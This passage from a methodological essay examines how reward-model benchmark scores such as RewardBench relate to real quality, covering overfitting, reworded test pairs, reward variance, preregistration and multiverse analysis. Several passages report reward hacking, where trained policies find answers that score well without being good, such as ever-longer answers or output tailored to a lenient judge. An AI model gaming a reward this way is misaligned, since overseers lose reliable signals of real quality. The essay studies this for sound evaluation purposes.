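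Gains show less sign of carrying over among models of the same size and family. LDL-Reward and the 27B Skywork model share a Gemma base, but LDL-Reward scores 0.7 points higher on RewardBench and 0.4 points lower on the newer benchmarks. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for every Gemma 27B variant with a modified loss function, none of which matched the Skywork model's average over all the benchmarks. Overfitting would produce this pattern, although the evidence covers a single family, and the researchers were comparing other teams' variants with their own model.

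In the last two rows, the 0.6B model is 9.1 points behind the older 27B model on RewardBench but 1.2 points ahead on the newer benchmarks. Its lead is uneven, since it trails by 14 points on RewardBench 2. The new models may have learned skills that RewardBench does not test, or their 26 million training pairs may suit some of the newer benchmarks especially well.

### Overfitting and its rivals

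A weak correlation between old and new scores can have causes other than overfitting. A harder new test can explain lower scores, such as the 20-point drop between the two versions of RewardBench, but not a weak correlation by itself, because a test that is harder for all models leaves their ranking much the same.

The newer test may also measure a different skill. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests is not necessarily good at spotting factual errors, so model rankings are likely to differ between benchmarks with different content, even if no model was tuned to either benchmark.

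The narrow spread among top scores also weakens the correlation between benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.8 across all models. Among leading models whose scores vary only a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.4, even without overfitting. Sampling error lowers it further, because a standard error of half a point is large when models are one or two points apart. The 31 models are also not independent, since 16 of the top 20 share a base model or very similar training data.

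To distinguish overfitting from these other explanations, researchers need models that nobody tuned to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues come closest to this. They compared scores on the two versions of RewardBench for outside models and for reward models they had trained themselves, mostly to explore different settings. The two scores were less correlated for the outside models, which they take as a possible sign that developers had tuned to the first version. A narrower range of scores among the outside models could also weaken the correlation. Those models were top performers, while the team's own models differed in base model, training data and learning rate, which may have widened their range of scores. The comparison would be more convincing if it used only models from both groups with similar scores on the first version.

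### Rewording the test pairs

Wu and colleagues took another approach in reWordBench, altering existing test pairs in 28 ways. The changes range from ordinary noise, such as speech transcription errors, to deliberately confusing additions, such as the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program. The researchers tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three language models that name the better answer. All ten lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

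A formatting flaw in the mathematics pairs explains one of the largest drops. In every pair, the correct solution put its final answer in a box, and the faulty one put it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore rank all 447 pairs correctly by scoring boxed answers higher, without checking any steps. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%.

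Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how many rankings depended on the format. Suppose the format alone decides a share $f$ of the pairs, and the model ranks the rest by content with accuracy $c$. Before the swap, every format-based ranking is right, and after it every one is wrong:

$$f+(1-f)c = 0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-f)c = 0.73$$

This gives $f = 22\%$ and $c = 94\%$. On this reading, the model judges most solutions well, but about a hundred of its correct rankings were due to the format.

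This does not prove that anyone tuned to RewardBench. Correct solutions with boxed answers are common in mathematics training data, so a reward model could learn to prefer boxed answers there. Either way, the score overstates the model's ability to check mathematics, and a team that keeps whatever raises the score will keep this preference.

Rewording also changed the ranking of the models. The best of the seven scoring models on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes, and Wu and colleagues infer that RewardBench may not rank models faithfully by quality. But the leader kept first place after the other ten changes, compared with about four expected if all seven models were equally good on the altered pairs, so some of its advantage seems to carry over. This estimate is rough because similar changes tend to favour the same models.

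A gain can also persist when the benchmark is reworded. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes using a language model to improve or worsen one quality of an answer at a time, such as its factual accuracy, and training reward models on the resulting pairs. The training data also paired answers with unrelated questions and labelled these pairs as ties, so that neither length nor style could earn a higher score. The paper reports gains of up to 5.4% on RewardBench, along with better results on reWordBench and in selecting answers. Because the training targets the superficial cues that rewording exposes, these results together are better evidence of real improvement than the RewardBench gain alone. However, reWordBench reuses RewardBench's prompts, so it does not test whether the gain carries over to new ones.

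### What a higher score is worth in selection

Even a gain that holds on new pairs is useful only if it leads to better answers. In best-of-N sampling, accuracy and answer quality should be closely linked, because the developer uses only the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling.

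The correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found across 113 reward models agrees with this. They do not give an interval in their main discussion, but the usual formula supplies one. For a correlation $r$ over $n$ models,

$$\text{95\% interval} = \tanh\left(\text{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The resulting interval for the correlation is 0.82 to 0.91. Many of the 113 models share a base model or training data, so the true interval is wider. If they provided only as much information as 25 independent models, the interval would be 0.72 to 0.94, and the correlation would still be strong.

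Small differences in benchmark score can mean little even when the correlation over a wide range of models is strong. Suppose the 113 benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the relation is roughly normal. The higher-scoring of two models then also selects better answers with the following probabilities.

| Lead on the benchmark | Chance of selecting better answers |
|---|---|
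| 1 point | 55% |
| 5 points | 73% |
| 10 points | 89% |

A developer can rely on the benchmark to choose between models that score 60 and 75, but a one-point lead reported in a paper is hardly better than a coin flip for choosing between models, even if the lead has no sampling error.

All 113 models chose among answers written by one language model, Tulu 3 8B. The correlation may differ for answers from a stronger model, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

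### What a higher score is worth in training

Evidence on training is scarcer because each reward model needs its own training run. In Malik and colleagues' experiment with 17 reward models, policy quality levelled off at an average of around 60 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. A sample that small gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least 0.63. The levelling off is good evidence against a strong relation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint over several training settings for each reward model, which may have hidden some differences.

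Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used each of nine leading reward models to choose preferred answers from sixteen candidates per prompt, for 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices by direct preference optimization, which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

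Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had led the leaderboard at 93.8, produced a policy rated 1,173, no better than the untrained Llama at 1,178. OffsetBias, with 89.0 on RewardBench, produced one rated 1,200. These ratings are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the 27-point gap between the two policies is probably real. But it is modest, equivalent to the OffsetBias policy winning about 54% of votes against the Skywork one.

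Frick and colleagues proposed their own benchmark, PPE, as a better guide. They name its pairwise accuracy on human votes as the best predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. But with only nine models, the confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The conditions were also favourable, because the test votes, many of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena. Picking the best of many measures also tends to inflate the correlation. With nine models, the best of 49 independent measures unrelated to the ratings would still show a correlation of about 0.7. The inflation here is smaller because the actual measures overlap heavily, and accuracy was the natural choice in any case.

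The same formula applied to other studies gives even wider intervals.

| Comparison | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues: benchmark score and selection | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues: PPE and human ratings after training | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Razin and colleagues: reward variance and improvement in training | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
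| Razin and colleagues: accuracy on standard pairs and improvement in training | 6 | −0.51 | −0.93 to 0.52 |

Weak correlations need as much scrutiny as strong ones. *R-Align* (2026) tests reward models that write out their reasons, and reports correlations of 0.22 to 0.38 between their accuracy on three benchmarks and the quality of the policies trained with them. On one benchmark, a score that also requires sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality. The accuracies on that benchmark all lay between 73% and 76%, and this narrow range alone could explain why accuracy correlated weakly. With ten models, a correlation of 0.37 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.81. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 29 reward models, each with its own trained policy.

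### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

Better evidence comes from experiments that change one property of a reward model at a time. Reinforcement learning uses the size of score differences as well as their order. Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over answers sampled from the current policy for a prompt. If those answers all get nearly the same score, the policy gets almost no signal about which to write more often.

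They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound does not depend on accuracy, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly but by such small margins that the policy barely improves during training.

To test this, they used the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for true human preferences. They built one reward model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them much closer scores, and trained five others in the normal way. The perfectly accurate model had a reward variance of 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Over three runs of each, the perfectly accurate model improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate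 ones. This comparison is stronger evidence than the correlations in the table, which rest on the same six reward models. It is also artificial, since nobody would deliberately build a reward model with scores so close together.

Accuracy still matters in longer training. With less accurate reward models, true quality stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy began to find answers that scored well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. For example, in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7B reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while a 72B one did not. The report found that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more than its RewardBench score.

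The best reward model also depends on the starting policy, which is the language model to be trained. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed between language models, so no single ranking could have been right for all of them.

Some ranking mistakes are harmless, and a few even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a simplified policy. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer 60% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. A reward model with correct scores first pushes the policy towards the mediocre answer, because it is better than average and comes up often. Progress can then stall for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this stall. Mistakes about answers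 that the policy almost never writes have almost no effect. Pairwise accuracy counts all errors equally. When Shang and colleagues weighted errors by their likely harm, the resulting score usually predicted the performance of trained policies better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

### A study of small judges

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) appears to show a more accurate judge training a worse policy. The researchers tested judges of four sizes that decide whether an answer to a science question meets each item on a list of criteria. Each judge is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a Qwen3 language model. The researchers measured agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts by macro-F1, an average over the "yes" and "no" verdicts that is 1 for perfect agreement.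 They then used judges of the same four sizes to train a policy.

| Size of the judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490 to 0.631 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573 to 0.708 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432 to 0.575 |

The 8B judge agreed best with GPT-4o but trained the weakest policy. That policy's score interval barely touches that of the policy trained with the 1.7B judge, and the difference of 0.137 is significant at the 1% level even without pairing the 100 test prompts. This supports a claim about these two policies, but it is much weaker evidence about the judges because the configuration lists only one random seed. If scores varied across repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the difference would rise from 0.050 to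 0.087, and the result would no longer be significant. Across the four judge sizes, the correlation between agreement and policy score is −0.24, with an interval from −0.98 to 0.94.

Xie and colleagues suggest low reward variance as the cause. Late in training, the 8B judge gave nearly every answer the maximum score, and the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt was 0.0005, against 0.032 for the 1.7B judge. These figures come from eight prompts per judge and were measured after the policies had changed. Reward hacking could equally explain them, if the policy had learned to write whatever the 8B judge accepted. One of the policy's answers contained repeated fragments of chat formatting and scored zero with GPT-4o. Measuring the variance at the start of training, before the policy could adapt to the judge, would help distinguish the two explanations.

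## Preregistration: fixing the comparison before seeing the result

Many inflated gains depend on decisions researchers make after seeing some results, such as which checkpoint, baseline or benchmark to report. In preregistration, researchers publish a dated plan for the comparison and its analysis before they see any results, so readers can later check the paper against it. A team that preregisters can still leave a disappointing result unpublished. Registered reports address this problem because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces the format to the mid-1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced a version of it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

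### How reasonable choices produce false gains

In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated psychology experiments with no real effect. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the data, adjust for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. Readers of a real paper would not notice such choices, because papers usually describe only the final analysis.

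Reward model researchers have similar freedoms. In the first section's table of RewardBench 2 results, the rubric judge leads the scalar model by 6.6 points when the six domains count equally, but by 2.8 points when every prompt counts equally. RewardBench 2 has a fixed rule for weighting, but a team that builds its own test set can choose either method after seeing both results.

Such choices can mislead even when nobody is searching for a good result. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. Suppose two reward models are equally good, and a team sees the new one lead on trick questions, one of four test sections. The team remembers that trick questions were part of the motivation for its method, so it runs a significance test on that section alone. Because it ran only one test, it sees nothing to correct for. But if the lead had appeared in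 the safety section, the team would have found an equally good reason to test that one. In effect it tests the best of four sections, and the chance of a false win for the new model is $1-0.975^4$, or 9.6%, instead of 2.5%.

Experiments on language models leave even more room for this. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, as it does with people. The experiment was run in 2,430 versions with different models, prompts and rules for outliers. Some versions showed a strong pull, some showed none, and others showed a push in the opposite direction.

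### Evidence from psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports that psychology journals had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Sampling error on the 52-point gap is about 12 points either way, so chance cannot explain it.

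The format may not account for the whole gap, because nobody assigned studies to the two groups at random. Researchers may choose registered reports for replications, or for effects they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in bias only "a plausible factor". Still, the 96% would be suspicious even without the comparison. With 80% power, a field that tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time. The 44% is what honest reporting would give if about half the hypotheses were true.

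Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two that compared preregistered studies of all kinds, including registered reports, with other studies. In the first, the share of positive results was 64% in preregistered studies and 79% in the others, and the median effect sizes were 0.16 and 0.36. In the second, the shares of positive results were 48% and 66%. Across all the comparisons, the share among ordinary papers varies from 66% to 96%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which papers researchers compare and how they count.

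Preregistration does not improve every aspect of a study. In the second comparison, 72% of preregistered studies gave a reason for their sample size, against 29% of the others, but studies that gave a reason did not tend to have larger samples. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes more favourable results from a study in which 353 researchers compared the quality of 29 registered reports with that of 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as clearly more rigorous and no less novel.

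### What machine learning has tried

Machine learning first tried preregistration through registered reports. CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) lists five papers from a first trial at a computer vision conference. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues then organised a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, arguing in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) that the field rewards high scores and leaves negative results unpublished. The workshop's proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 full papers. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, according to its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists only three papers with results. Some of the other seven teams may have published elsewhere, as they were free to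 do. None of these 31 papers is about reward models. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, saw no sign that the workshops had changed practice.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter procedure without reviewers. Before training, researchers register the question, data, metric and baselines. Before testing, they register the finished model and any changes to the plan. Six doctoral students tried this while predicting signs of depression from a survey of teenagers. Afterwards, Hofman's team asked the students what they would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three described steps that involved going back to the test data, even though they had just learned why they should not. The sample is tiny, but the answers suggest that a preregistration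 form helps little unless the people using it have some training in its purpose.

Preregistration has become more common in research on language models. At least a dozen preregistered studies appeared between June and November 2026, although none compares trained reward models. Han and Kim (2026) came closest in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, where five language models judged 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that visitors to Chatbot Arena had voted on. Before requesting the judgments, Han and Kim froze the prompt, sample, hypotheses and analysis code and recorded a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them.

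The researchers predicted that the judges would rank nine chatbots much as the voters did, with a median rank correlation above 0.8. The median was 0.67, and they reported that the prediction had failed. Individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, so without a threshold fixed in advance, the researchers could easily have emphasized the two judges that reached 0.89.

Han and Kim also departed from their plan. They had registered six judges but dropped one after seeing results for three of the others, because they had not opened the account needed to run it. Including it would not have made the failed prediction succeed, since even a perfect correlation would have raised the median only to 0.78. But it could have changed the result for a prediction that did succeed, which was that conclusions shared by judges from two companies match the voters' conclusions more often than a single judge's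 do. That result rests on three judges instead of the planned four, and the improvement came entirely from filtering out one poor judge's mistakes. Readers can work this out only because the plan is public.

Failed predictions are common in the other studies too. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) reports negative results in 17 of 18 concluded studies. For *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), the sentence to be published under each verdict was written in advance, and the verdict was "not supported". *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that a primary test narrowly missed significance, at p = 0.069. By contrast, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) found support for all five hypotheses in one registered group. A dozen studies by researchers who chose to preregister cannot show that preregistration caused this candour,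 but they do show that the format works for language model experiments.

### A one-page plan for a reward model comparison

In this invented plan, a laboratory wants to claim that its new loss function is better than the standard one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new loss produces more accurate reward models than the standard Bradley-Terry loss on new prompts of the four kinds below. |
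| Recipes | Both start from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and use the same 80,000 preference pairs for one epoch. Only the loss and the learning rate may differ. |
| Tuning budget | Twelve runs per recipe: four listed learning rates with three seeds each. For each recipe, keep the rate with the highest average accuracy on 2,000 validation pairs. |
| Seeds | Twelve further runs per recipe, with seeds 101 to 112. Report all 24. Restart a crashed run with the same seed. |
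| Test set | 4,000 new pairs, one per prompt, with 1,000 each on facts, instructions, mathematics and safety. SHA-256 hash of the file: 5e0c71… Nobody has scored a model on it. |
| Metric and weighting | Pairwise accuracy, with half credit for equal scores. The four domains count equally. |
| Smallest gain of interest | 2 percentage points. |
| Test | A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the recipes' average accuracies, allowing for variation between runs and between prompts. |
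| Stopping rule | Score the test set once, after all 24 runs have finished. Add no runs or pairs afterwards. |
| Failure | If the interval lies wholly below 2 points, the new loss brings no worthwhile gain. If it includes both 0 and 2, the result is inconclusive. Any other interval supports the claim. |

If runs vary as much as they did in Ai2's repeated training and 8% of pairs are discordant, the interval would extend about 1.3 points either way. The laboratory would then report support slightly more than 80% of the time if the true gain were 2 points, and would report failure about as often if there were no gain. All 48 runs would take about 3,100 GPU hours, or 40% of the minimum for the sweep by Malik and colleagues.

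The entry on failure matters most, because without it a laboratory can describe almost any result as promising. Papers are most likely to leave out the tuning budget. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering either the range of settings or the algorithm that will search it, so a team doesn't need to know the best learning rate in advance.

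Two additions would strengthen the plan. Following Hofman and colleagues, the laboratory could file a second dated note after tuning but before anyone opens the test set, listing the chosen learning rates and hashes of the 24 checkpoints. It could also include the project's history, as in Vaccaro's template. If the laboratory tried thirty loss functions before settling on this one, readers should know, although that earlier search cannot inflate the result on a fresh test set.

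### Objections

Much of reward model development is exploratory, and engineers rarely know in advance what will work. Søgaard and colleagues cite a study which found that multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, transfers knowledge best between languages with similar grammar, a pattern the researchers could hardly have listed beforehand. Preregistration does not restrict this kind of exploration, because a laboratory can try a hundred ideas without registering any and write a plan only when it wants to claim that the winner beats the standard recipe. A plan can also save time. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of software that detects faked videos, researchers followed a rule set in advance and stopped work on a design that had missed its target, which saved about 270 hours of training. A more serious worry than lost exploration is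 that reviewers may come to favour preregistered papers, pushing researchers towards safe questions.

A harder objection is that everyone has already seen the public test sets. Søgaard and colleagues point out that few language-processing papers introduce new data, so requiring registration before data collection would exclude most of them. A plan written today for the first RewardBench would be of little use because developers have known for years which changes raise its scores, so the plan above requires new pairs.

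In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument register their prompt and analysis, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards. To test the idea, they built two tasks with no real effect. In one, models judged which of two days' meals had fewer calories, and the later day should have been chosen half the time. A false finding was any combination of model and prompt settings that chose the later day at least 53% of the time. On the next model, 32 of 44 false findings disappeared in this task and 17 of 23 in the other. In the team's own preregistered run, 6 of 7 disappeared across both tasks.

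The 73% success rate on the calorie task is close to what chance would give. Only 24% of all valid combinations in the published results reached the threshold, so if reaching it on one model were unrelated to reaching it on the next, about 76% of the false findings should have disappeared. Most of the false findings were evidently due to luck, and testing on new meals would probably have exposed them as well. For reward models, the equivalent is to register a comparison on the next benchmark to be released, or on prompts that users write after a stated date.

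Plans can also be vague. Several of Hofman and colleagues' students needed reminders to commit to one way of handling missing data, and one wanted to register two different kinds of model. It is useful to check whether an outsider could run the whole analysis from the plan alone.

Teams can ignore a plan, or explore first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. But the record has to be trustworthy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports keeping its plan in the team's own version-control system, which it calls "self-registration". Such systems take dates from the user's own computer, so a date proves little unless a third party also recorded it. For the study of written theories, the paper uses timestamps from outside services. Automatic enforcement can fail too. Lu describes a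 program designed to block publication of any study without an earlier plan, but later discovered that nobody had connected it.

A preregistration should state what happens if the researchers deviate from it. The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) reduced every claim to "descriptive only" if the researchers recorded a deviation, and they followed this rule when they recorded one. The rule is stricter than most studies need, but it removes the temptation to call every deviation minor. No rule protects against errors in the analysis, however. One of Lu's registered checks passed with a correlation of 0.52, which fell to 0.05 after filler text that did not belong in the data was removed.

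Finally, some researchers object that the field moves too fast for preregistration. This is a fair criticism of registered reports. At the 2021 workshop, authors submitted proposals in September and had until the following May to submit results. But ordinary preregistration involves no reviewers and adds perhaps a day of writing. Even waiting for the next language model to be released would have taken 14.5 days on average over the period Thomas and colleagues studied. Vaccaro argues that cheap, fast experiments also make a plan more useful, because a team can run many versions and report only one. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, nearly 130,000 requests to language model judges took 24 hours and cost $237.

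### Sealed test sets and limits on submissions

The organiser of a sealed test set keeps the labels secret and scores the models that teams submit. Hofman and colleagues describe this as part of the common task framework, in which everyone works on the same problem with the same public training data. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that benchmark developers hold back some items for this purpose and add canary strings, unique markers that later reveal whether a model's training data included the benchmark.

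If teams can submit as often as they like, their best score will be inflated even when the labels are secret, as in a configuration search. Limiting each team to one submission removes that inflation, but organisers have to enforce the limit. In 2015 the ImageNet organisers found that a Baidu team had used about 30 accounts to submit some 200 times, when the rules allowed two submissions a week.

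| Cause of a false gain | Preregistered plan, public test set | Sealed test set, one submission |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the metric after seeing results | Prevented if the team follows the plan | Prevented if the organiser sets the metric |
| Picking the best checkpoint on the test set | Prevented if the team follows the plan | Prevented |
| Test pairs in the training data | Not prevented | Prevented unless the pairs leak |
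| Poorly tuned baseline | Visible in the plan | Not prevented |
| One lucky seed presented as a better recipe | Visible in the plan | Not prevented |
| Unpublished failures | Visible if the plan is public | Visible if the organiser publishes every score |

A sealed test set with a single submission is a better safeguard than preregistration for a claim about one checkpoint, because it depends less on the team's discipline. It does much less for a claim about a training recipe, because the organiser sees only the finished model and cannot tell whether it was the best of twenty seeds or how much effort went into the baseline. A claim about a recipe still needs a plan that fixes the tuning budgets and seeds. The team can then have every registered run scored on the sealed set.

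## Multiverse analysis: reporting a gain under every defensible choice

A preregistered plan commits researchers to one analysis, but other analyses may be just as reasonable and give a different result. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run the analysis under every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. Readers can then see whether a gain holds in all of them or depends on a particular choice, such as how a benchmark's sections are weighted.

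### One dataset, 120 analyses

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by reanalysing a study of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious on the fertile days of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). For this analysis, they had to decide which days count as fertile, how to predict the next period, whether a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" is single, and whom to exclude.

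Where possible, Steegen's team took the alternatives from the original researchers' papers, which contained five definitions of the fertile days. The options give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 60 are internally inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

In a follow-up study of 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant effect. The results depended heavily on how the ambiguous answer about dating was classified, since most analyses that counted women who gave that answer as being in relationships found no significant effect. Steegen et al. recommend wording the question more clearly, which would remove the choice.

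A specification curve shows the same kind of analysis in a graph. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) sort the estimates from smallest to largest and mark under each one which choices produced it. They also test whether the whole set of results could have arisen by chance. According to FORRT's glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis*, this test and the style of graph distinguish the method from multiverse analysis.

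A configuration search also tries many options but keeps the best result, which is too high on average. A multiverse analysis gives weak and strong results equal weight. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman et al., 2022) compared the two approaches by tuning two settings of a simple classifier for breast cancer samples. A search for the best accuracy pointed to a single region of good settings. Spreading the same number of trials over the whole range revealed a long plateau of combinations that worked equally well.

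### The choices in a reward model comparison

Some choices are different ways of answering one question, while others change the question.

| Choice | Options that can answer the same question | A change of question |
|---|---|---|
| Section weights | Sections count equally, or pairs do | Weights that match one product's traffic |
| Equal scores | Half credit, or no credit | |
| Subsets | All of them, or all except one with known faults | Leaving out Safety when the claim is about general quality |
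| Prompt format for a language model judge | Pick the best answer, or rate each one | |
| Seed | Any seed, if the claim is about a recipe | Testing new seeds when the claim is about one checkpoint |
| Baseline | Several well-tuned runs of the standard recipe | The best public model, whatever its size and data |
| Label cleaning | Original labels, or labels that annotators rechecked blind | Dropping every pair on which annotators disagree |

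Dropping the disputed pairs, for instance, leaves only clear-cut cases in the test. A model may gain accuracy on those and lose it on close calls, and both results can be correct.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) proposed sorting options by whether researchers have good reason to consider them equivalent, good reason to consider them unequal, or no way to tell. Only equivalent and undecided options belong together in a multiverse. *Multicurious*, a guide to the method (Short et al., 2026), points out that researchers' choices are often defensible but seldom rest on strong theory. Many choices will therefore be undecided.

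Whether to vary the section weights depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that its model is better for a customer service chatbot, the intended use should determine the weights. If it claims only that the model is better in general, several weightings are reasonable, and published benchmarks use different ones. Wu and colleagues average over all altered pairs in reWordBench, whereas the original RewardBench averages over sections.

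### ArmoRM under four weightings

A benchmark's headline score is a weighted average, so the gap between two models is a weighted average of their gaps in each section. With $\Delta_k$ for the gap in section $k$ and $w_k$ for its weight,

$$\text{gain} = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

A model that leads in every section therefore leads under any weighting. A lead can reverse only if the model is behind somewhere.

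ArmoRM's headline score of 89.0 on the first RewardBench counts the older preference sets at half weight, a rule that Lambert and colleagues chose partly because those sets are noisy and lack clearly defined tasks. Its plain mean over the four main sections is 90.8. If every pair in those sections counts equally, its score is

$$\frac{358 \times 96.9 + 456 \times 76.8 + 740 \times 92.2 + 1431 \times 97.3}{2985} \approx 92.9$$

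The score rises because Reasoning, ArmoRM's best section, contains 48% of the pairs, while Chat Hard, its worst, contains 15%. The figure is approximate because code and mathematics count equally within the published Reasoning score.

The next table also shows two gaps between models, calculated before rounding. One is ArmoRM's lead over the runner-up, a preference model from the same developers. The other is the lead of RM-Mistral-7B, an ordinary reward model, over StableLM 2 12B, a chat model that RewardBench scores by the probabilities it assigns to answers.

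| Weighting | ArmoRM | ArmoRM's lead over the runner-up | RM-Mistral's lead over StableLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sections, older sets at half weight | 89.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Five sections, all equal | 87.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Four main sections, all equal | 90.8 | 3.7 | −1.3 |
| Four main sections, every pair equal | 92.9 | 3.4 | −4.4 |

ArmoRM's score varies by 5.4 points, but its lead over the runner-up varies by less than one point. The runner-up is ahead only in Chat and, very slightly, on the older sets. Among the four main sections, Chat would need 79% of the weight to reverse the order if the other three shared the rest equally.

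RM-Mistral's lead over StableLM is fragile because it depends on the older sets, where RM-Mistral scores 75.3 and StableLM scores 48.4, slightly below random guessing. Whether those sets should count depends on what a reward model is for, which can't be determined by averaging the four rows.

Mixing two weightings in one comparison is an error. Liu and colleagues list ArmoRM at 90.8, the four-section figure, while Lambert's team list it at 89.0 under the other weighting. A new model that scores 90.0 on the four sections would appear to beat ArmoRM by a point if compared with the 89.0, although it trails by 0.8 when both models are scored on the four sections.

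Counting every pair in all five sections equally is hard to defend, because the older sets would make up 85% of the total and a single summarisation dataset 45%. ArmoRM would score about 77 under this weighting.

### Eight loss functions and five Chat pairs

Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2 27B as a reward model with eight loss functions and scored each version once on RewardBench. The standard Bradley-Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, and they write in the introduction that it "consistently outperforms alternative approaches".

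The table adds two other ways of combining the published section scores. The mean win rate is the share of the other seven losses that a loss outscores in a section, counting ties as half, averaged over the four sections.

| Loss function | How it differs from the standard loss | Sections equal | Pairs equal | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | | 93.8 | 94.3 | 46% |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | Divides the score difference by a constant | 93.7 | 94.5 | 68% |
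| Focal | Gives more weight to pairs the model finds hard | 93.6 | 94.4 | 68% |
| Focal with penalty | Also discourages near-ties | 93.4 | 94.3 | 52% |
| Hinge | Ignores a pair once the lead reaches a set margin | 93.3 | 94.2 | 48% |
| Tempered log | Replaces the logarithm with a differently curved function | 92.9 | 93.8 | 36% |
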